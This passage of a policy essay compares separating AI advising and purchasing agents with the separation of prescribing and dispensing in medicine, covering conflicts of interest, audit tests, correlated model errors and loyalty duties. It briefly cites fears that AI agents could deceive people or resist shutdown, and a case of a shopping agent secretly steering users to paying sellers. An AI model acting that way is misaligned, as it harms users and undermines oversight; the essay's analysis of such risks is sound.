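The philosopher Benjamin Lange gives the strongest reason to doubt that advising and executing can be separated. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) treats AI developers as fiduciaries, people who must act in someone else's interest because that person depends on their judgement. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, and otherwise keep it from shaping their judgement. If they can do neither, they must stop the activity.

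Lange argues that conflicts of interest are easier to neutralise in medicine and finance than in AI, because a financial adviser's commission, for example, is separate from the advice. In a commercial AI assistant, usage metrics are closely tied to what the developer trains the model to do. If so, the model itself is biased, and sending the order to another company won't remove the bias.

This objection is strongest for engagement, the time and attention that users give a product. A company could in principle collect a fee on sales without using it in training or including it in the model's input. The contrast with medicine is also less sharp than Lange suggests. Doctors who had earned a margin on drugs for decades kept their prescribing habits when the margin ended, and a model trained while its developer earned from purchases might likewise keep recommending them. If so, a split would also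 require retraining the model, or at least testing its advice.

Other income could also bias the advice again. Chinese hospitals that lost their drug markup did more tests and operations, and Korean manufacturers went on paying doctors who no longer sold drugs. An AI company that lost its sales fees could charge for placement in its recommendations or train its agent to prolong conversations. According to Lange, training on feedback that tracks users' real benefit creates no conflict of interest, while training on retention or revenue creates a direct one. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute for that feedback, and they become a question of loyalty if the developer knows they mislead but leaves them alone because correcting them would reduce engagement.

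How the adviser's performance is judged also matters. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) divides paid advice into three stages: advisers recommend, the person they advise chooses, and an institution evaluates and pays for the advice. One model can do all three in a single step, which the paper describes as attractive but hard to audit. Advice should influence the choice, but letting it influence the result that determines the adviser's pay is dangerous. For example, an adviser paid for every purchase that users rate highly could earn more by praising the product after it arrives, even if a separate agent made the purchase.

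### Which arrangements would be a real split?

Two agents can have different names, instructions and tasks and still earn money for the same company. The medical cases help tell such arrangements apart.

| AI arrangement | Medical counterpart | What still rewards slanted advice |
|---|---|---|
| One agent advises and buys, and its operator earns a sales fee | Dispensing doctor | The fee |
| One company runs an advising agent and an executing agent | Clinic with an on-site pharmacist | The fee, which reaches the same company |
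| A separate company executes orders, nearly all from one adviser | Gateway pharmacy | Nothing, unless the executor shares its profit or has the same owner |
| A seller or executor pays the adviser for referrals | Rebate | The payment |
| The user pays the adviser and chooses an unconnected executor | Independent pharmacy | Pressure to please or retain the user |

Many current systems fit the second row. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe how FedEx is building manager, audit and worker agents for its logistics. *AgenticAITA* (2026) describes an experimental trading system in which one agent analyses the market, another assesses the risk and a third places the trade. Its designers wanted to avoid the confirmation bias that can arise when one model does everything. In a live session, the analyst declined to propose a trade in 8.3% of cases, and the risk manager rejected 3.5% of the proposals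 it received.

That rejection rate is a little higher than the 2.0% of prescriptions that Japanese pharmacists query, but neither rate measures how often the checkers were right. An internal reviewer may well improve decisions, but it doesn't reduce a conflict of interest, because the company that profits from the trade also writes the reviewer's instructions.

The fourth row needs the widest definition, because a referral payment could take the form of a discount on computing, a share of advertising income or early access to a shop's data. A ban only on sales commissions would not cover any of these, much as Taiwan's dispensing rules did not cover rebates.

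### When would a company build its own executor?

A law might require separate executing agents but exempt companies that run a certified one themselves, as Taiwan exempted clinics with a pharmacist. The rule for when a clinic should hire can be adapted to software. A company gains from building its own executor when

monthly orders > F ÷ (m − h)

F is the executor's fixed monthly cost for things like engineers, certification and insurance. The company makes a profit of m on each order it executes itself, after computing and customer support costs, and earns h on each order it hands to someone else.

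All the numbers in the table are invented. In the first row, the company earns $6, a 3% fee on a $200 order, and spends $1 carrying out the order.

| Invented case | F per month | m | h | Orders needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $50,000 | $5.00 | $0 | 10,000 |
| Expensive computing | $50,000 | $0.50 | $0 | 100,000 |
| Strict certification | $5 million | $5.00 | $0 | 1 million |
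| Good pay for handing orders over | $50,000 | $5.00 | $4.50 | 100,000 |
| Equal pay for handing orders over | $50,000 | $5.00 | $5.00 | No number is enough |

In the basic case, a service with a million orders a month would earn $5 million from execution and spend 1% of it, or $50,000, on the fixed cost. A Taiwanese clinic with 2,000 visits a month, about twice the threshold, would have spent half of its gain on the pharmacist. Large AI companies would rarely find an executor too expensive, so an exemption would cover most of the market.

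The main qualification is the cost of computing. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market for AI agents. Forkast, a technology news site, reports that the authority saw the cost of running models as a major barrier to entry, because it grows with use and can far exceed training costs for smaller companies. This cost lowers m in the formula, and could make execution unprofitable for a small company but still worthwhile for a larger one with cheaper computing.

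Stricter certification would have a similar effect. A fixed cost of $5 million a month would keep small companies out of execution and leave the largest with the exemption, as happened with clinics in Taiwan. Raising h works better, but a company paid h for every order it hands over still earns more by recommending purchases. Paying it for each consultation, whether or not the user buys, avoids this.

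US medicine provides a second example of the risk in such exemptions. The Stark Law of 1989 bars doctors from referring patients in the public Medicare and Medicaid programmes to outside facilities they have a financial interest in, but exempts services within their own practices. Chen, Gertler and Yang report that 27% of physician groups expanded imaging in their offices over two decades. Medicare's spending on imaging grew by an average of 13% a year, and more than two-thirds of it was for scans in doctors' offices. Scanners also became better and more useful over the same period, so the exemption can't explain all of the growth.

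### What could agent logs reveal?

A regulator looking for hidden ties between advisers and executors could apply Taiwan's concentration test to orders. An adviser that sent 9,500 of its 10,000 orders to one executor would score 0.95.

In Taiwan, a high score could mean only that the pharmacy was next door. With AI agents, it could reflect default settings or shops that restrict which agents may buy from them. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, reports that Amazon has repeatedly changed its site's rules to keep out AI agents, and that eBay's user agreement now bans "buy-for-me agents". If only one executor may buy from a shop, every adviser will send that shop's orders to it. The test should therefore count only orders that at least two executors could have filled.

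Agent logs could also record every product the adviser considered, with its price and the fee attached. The insurance claims that Chen, Chou and Hwang used did not show these alternatives. Suppose a rival executor offered the identical product for less on 4,000 of those 10,000 orders, and the adviser still sent 3,700 of them to its usual partner. Faster delivery or easier returns might explain some of these choices, but the regulator would know which orders to ask about.

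In the most convincing test, a regulator could give the same adviser the same thousand requests twice, changing only which seller pays a fee, and compare the recommendations. Lu's experiment with doctors in Beijing similarly varied whether the hospital stood to make the sale, but no two visits to a doctor are identical. The company would have to supply the version and product rankings its customers get, because a clean test copy would not show whether fees affect the advice those customers receive.

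The records needed to do this are missing for now. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that an agent usually signs in with its user's credentials, so a shop sees only the user and nothing links the order to the company behind the agent. They want agents to carry identifiers that show who runs them and what the user has authorised. The US standards agency NIST began work on agent standards in February 2026. A bill that Senator Mark Warner drafted in June would create a public registry of trusted agent providers, but would not require them to use NIST's standard once the agency publishes it. A regulator would also need to know who owns each executor, because an adviser could otherwise hide a tie by splitting its orders between two executors with the same owner.

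### Two agents with the same blind spots

A doctor and a pharmacist have different training and usually notice different things, but two AI agents may be copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer substantially more often if they came from the same developer or shared a base design. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

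The measure matters because a checker that makes the same mistake as the adviser raises no objection. Suppose an adviser gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong, and an executor that works out its own answers gets 40 of the same 1,000 wrong. If they agree on the wrong answer in 30 cases, 30 bad orders go through. If the executor still gets 40 wrong but they agree on the wrong answer in only 10 cases, 10 bad orders go through, and the adviser's other 90 errors produce disagreements that someone can look into.

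Choosing the most accurate model as the checker may protect less than its test scores suggest. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that reliance on a few underlying models could create a single point of failure and let errors cascade. Three companies hold most of the market, so an executor from a different company may still run on the same model as the adviser. Requiring separate ownership would not prevent this, so a split meant to catch errors would also need to require separate models. That second requirement would be unnecessary if the split were meant only to remove a sales fee.

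### What the executor needs to see

A pharmacist who sees only a prescription can check the dose but not the diagnosis. An executing agent that sees only an order can check even less. If the order is for a laptop, the agent can confirm that the laptop is in stock and the card works. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without scrutiny. Current models comply with nearly anything that does not trigger a safety rule, and in a long chain of agents a small misunderstanding can pass from one to the next. Tomašev and colleagues want agents that can recognise when a permissible request is ambiguous enough to question.

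| The executor receives | It can catch | It still misses |
|---|---|---|
| The order alone | Failed payments, items out of stock | A laptop the user never asked for |
| Also the user's request and spending limit | The wrong item, or one over budget | A cheaper laptop that would have done as well |
| Also the options the adviser compared, with prices | A poor choice among those options | Options the adviser left out |
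| Also the adviser's income from each option | Possible favouritism | A slant from training |

The request should come directly from the user, because a biased adviser could summarise the user's needs to fit the product. Even the last row does not reveal products the adviser never found, so for expensive purchases the executor would have to do a brief search of its own.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks requiring a lot of context expose more private data. More context is also likely to bring more false alarms, as happened when a Japanese hospital added laboratory results to its prescriptions. But Tomašev and colleagues also note that malicious users can break a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces, so an executor that sees only one piece has little chance of detecting the harm.

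An executor should refuse an order that goes beyond what the user has authorised. If the order doesn't match the original request, it should ask the user rather than the adviser. If the user doesn't reply, the executor can go ahead with a purchase that can be undone, such as a laptop with free returns, but should wait on one that can't, such as a non-refundable flight. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want stricter controls on irreversible actions. They also suggest letting short, low-stakes tasks skip the extra procedures when the checks would take more effort than the task is worth, an exemption that separation in medicine doesn't have.

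The executor should also charge for each order it reviews, not only for those it completes, or every refusal would cost it a fee.

### Proposals for advisers that cannot act

Several AI researchers have proposed separating advice from action, but mostly to prevent accidents or loss of control. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and does not act. They fear that current training methods could lead agents to deceive people or protect themselves from shutdown. Their system would help with research and serve as a guardrail on agents that do act. It would not remove the dispensing doctor's conflict of interest, because a shop could own an adviser that never acts and have it recommend the shop's products.

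Drexler proposes "open agencies", in which some models generate plans, others criticise them and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps. He argues that separate models must write their plans down for one another, so people can read and reject plans that a single agent could keep hidden. In his everyday example of travel planning, the limited final task is making the reservations. A related essay, *Role Architectures*, adds that it is much easier to make a model behave well in one narrow role than in all possible circumstances.

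Drexler stresses that these are roles, and that one powerful model could fill all of them. Separating the roles may be enough to make plans visible, but it falls short of what the medical reforms attempted, because the design doesn't determine who owns the parts or how they earn money.

### Proposals for loyal agents

Lawyers have instead focused on whom an agent serves. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a platform that secretly instructs its shopping agent to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. A human agent who followed such instructions would breach the duty of loyalty, which gives all the benefits of the agent's work to the client. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that an agent can be helpful without being loyal, for example by finding a user a good product but passing over a better deal.

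Genasci Smith and colleagues would place a duty of loyalty on companies, because software has no assets and cannot be sued. They propose four obligations:

- disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, including referral fees
- do not steer users to the company's own or its partners' products in ways that materially harm their interests
- use data from the agent's work only for the user's instructions, unless the user agrees to more
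- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions

They don't consider disclosure enough by itself, since users often never see the options an agent rejected and may have no alternative if they dislike the terms. The duty they propose would apply only when an agent acts with authority a user has delegated, starting with regulated fields such as health care and finance. It might not cover an agent that gives advice but leaves the purchase to someone else. If so, a company could split its agent in two and escape the duty for the advising half, even if that half caused the harm.

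*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes remedies close to Lange's. An agent with a conflict of interest should disclose it, eliminate it or, if it is serious enough, decline to answer. Lange would also have the company separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design and train the model, and keep records of why they made each decision. Lange holds that a conflicted decision is a breach even if it turns out well, as when a trustee puts a client's money into the trustee's own successful business. A regulator who adopted this view would not have to prove that any user overpaid.

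A duty may not be enough. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* offers real-estate agents as a model, because one agent cannot represent both buyer and seller. But agents apparently got better results for themselves than for the clients they owed loyalty. Levitt and Syverson's 2008 study, cited by Chen, Gertler and Yang, found that agents' own homes sold for more than their clients' comparable homes. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce the duty they propose, since each user loses little and rarely finds out. This favors a structural rule, because a regulator can check compliance by looking at ownership and payments.

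### Proposals to separate agents from platforms

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that users should control their own agents. They expect companies that already dominate search, shopping and social media to build agents that favour their own products and those of advertisers. An "agent advocate" would run on the user's device or in a private cloud and have no obligations to a platform. To make such agents possible, they call for publicly available models and computing, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from blocking outside agents. They also raise the option of barring large platforms from controlling agents that stand between users and sensitive services such as banking and health care.

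An agent advocate would both advise and act for the user, much as a lawyer advises a client and then negotiates for that client. Kapoor and colleagues separate the user's side from the platform's side. If the user pays and no seller does, the first of the four premises fails, and a split would remove little conflict. South Korea's new law on telemedicine platforms makes a similar distinction, since it stops a platform from owning a drug wholesaler but not from helping patients find a pharmacy.

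The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings, could already help with part of this. CERRE's *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* (2025), from a European think tank on regulation, examines how the Act's rules on ranking, default settings and interoperability might apply to AI agents. A rule against self-preference would not by itself stop an agent from favouring an unrelated seller that pays it a commission.

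### The case for one agent

The best argument for a single agent is that it has more context. An agent that has read a user's email can take into account that a trip is for a funeral and that an evening arrival would be too late. If the first-choice flight sells out, a separate executor without that context might book a cheaper connection that arrives in the evening. The user could give the executor the relevant facts, but someone has to decide which facts are relevant and will sometimes choose wrongly.

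An agent that both advises and buys also learns from its purchases. It finds out at checkout that a hotel adds a $40 cleaning fee, while an adviser that never books may keep recommending the hotel without knowing about the fee. Iizuka found something similar in Japan, where doctors who sold drugs were more attentive to what patients would have to pay. An executor could report final prices to the adviser. That would solve most of the problem, as long as the adviser's pay does not depend on the reports.

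Inconvenience is a weaker objection to a split here than in medicine, because a patient must travel and wait, while one program can pass an order to another in seconds. Users may still prefer a single product. Kapoor and colleagues concede that platforms have advantages in data, computing, engineering and security, and that people may choose platform agents for the same reasons they now choose platform chatbots. They reply that there is a spectrum between the two kinds of agent, and that policy should move as far towards the user's side as is feasible and safe. They also admit that a company could start out loyal to its users and change later.

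A second company also has to charge for its work. In Japan, the added pharmacy fees probably exceeded the savings on drugs. Suppose slanted advice makes users overpay by 2%, and an independent executor charges $1 an order. The split would then save users money only on orders above $50. A user would save $3 on a $200 hotel room but lose 60 cents on $20 of groceries.

Finally, one company is easier to hold responsible than two. If the wrong laptop arrives, the adviser's operator can blame the executor, and the executor's operator can blame the order it received. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose, whoever accepts a task is responsible for all of it, including work passed on to others. The user would claim against the first company, which could then recover the money from the second. This works well when the adviser hires the executor, but an executor that depends on one adviser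 for work will hesitate to question its orders. If the user hires each separately, the executor is more independent, but the user needs a record of what the adviser recommended and what the executor received to show which made the mistake.

ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, sees AI assistants built into larger platforms as a new case of an old competition question about firms that own several stages of a service and may favour themselves. On that view, regulators would judge each combination by its effects instead of banning it in advance, but effects on advice are hard to observe.
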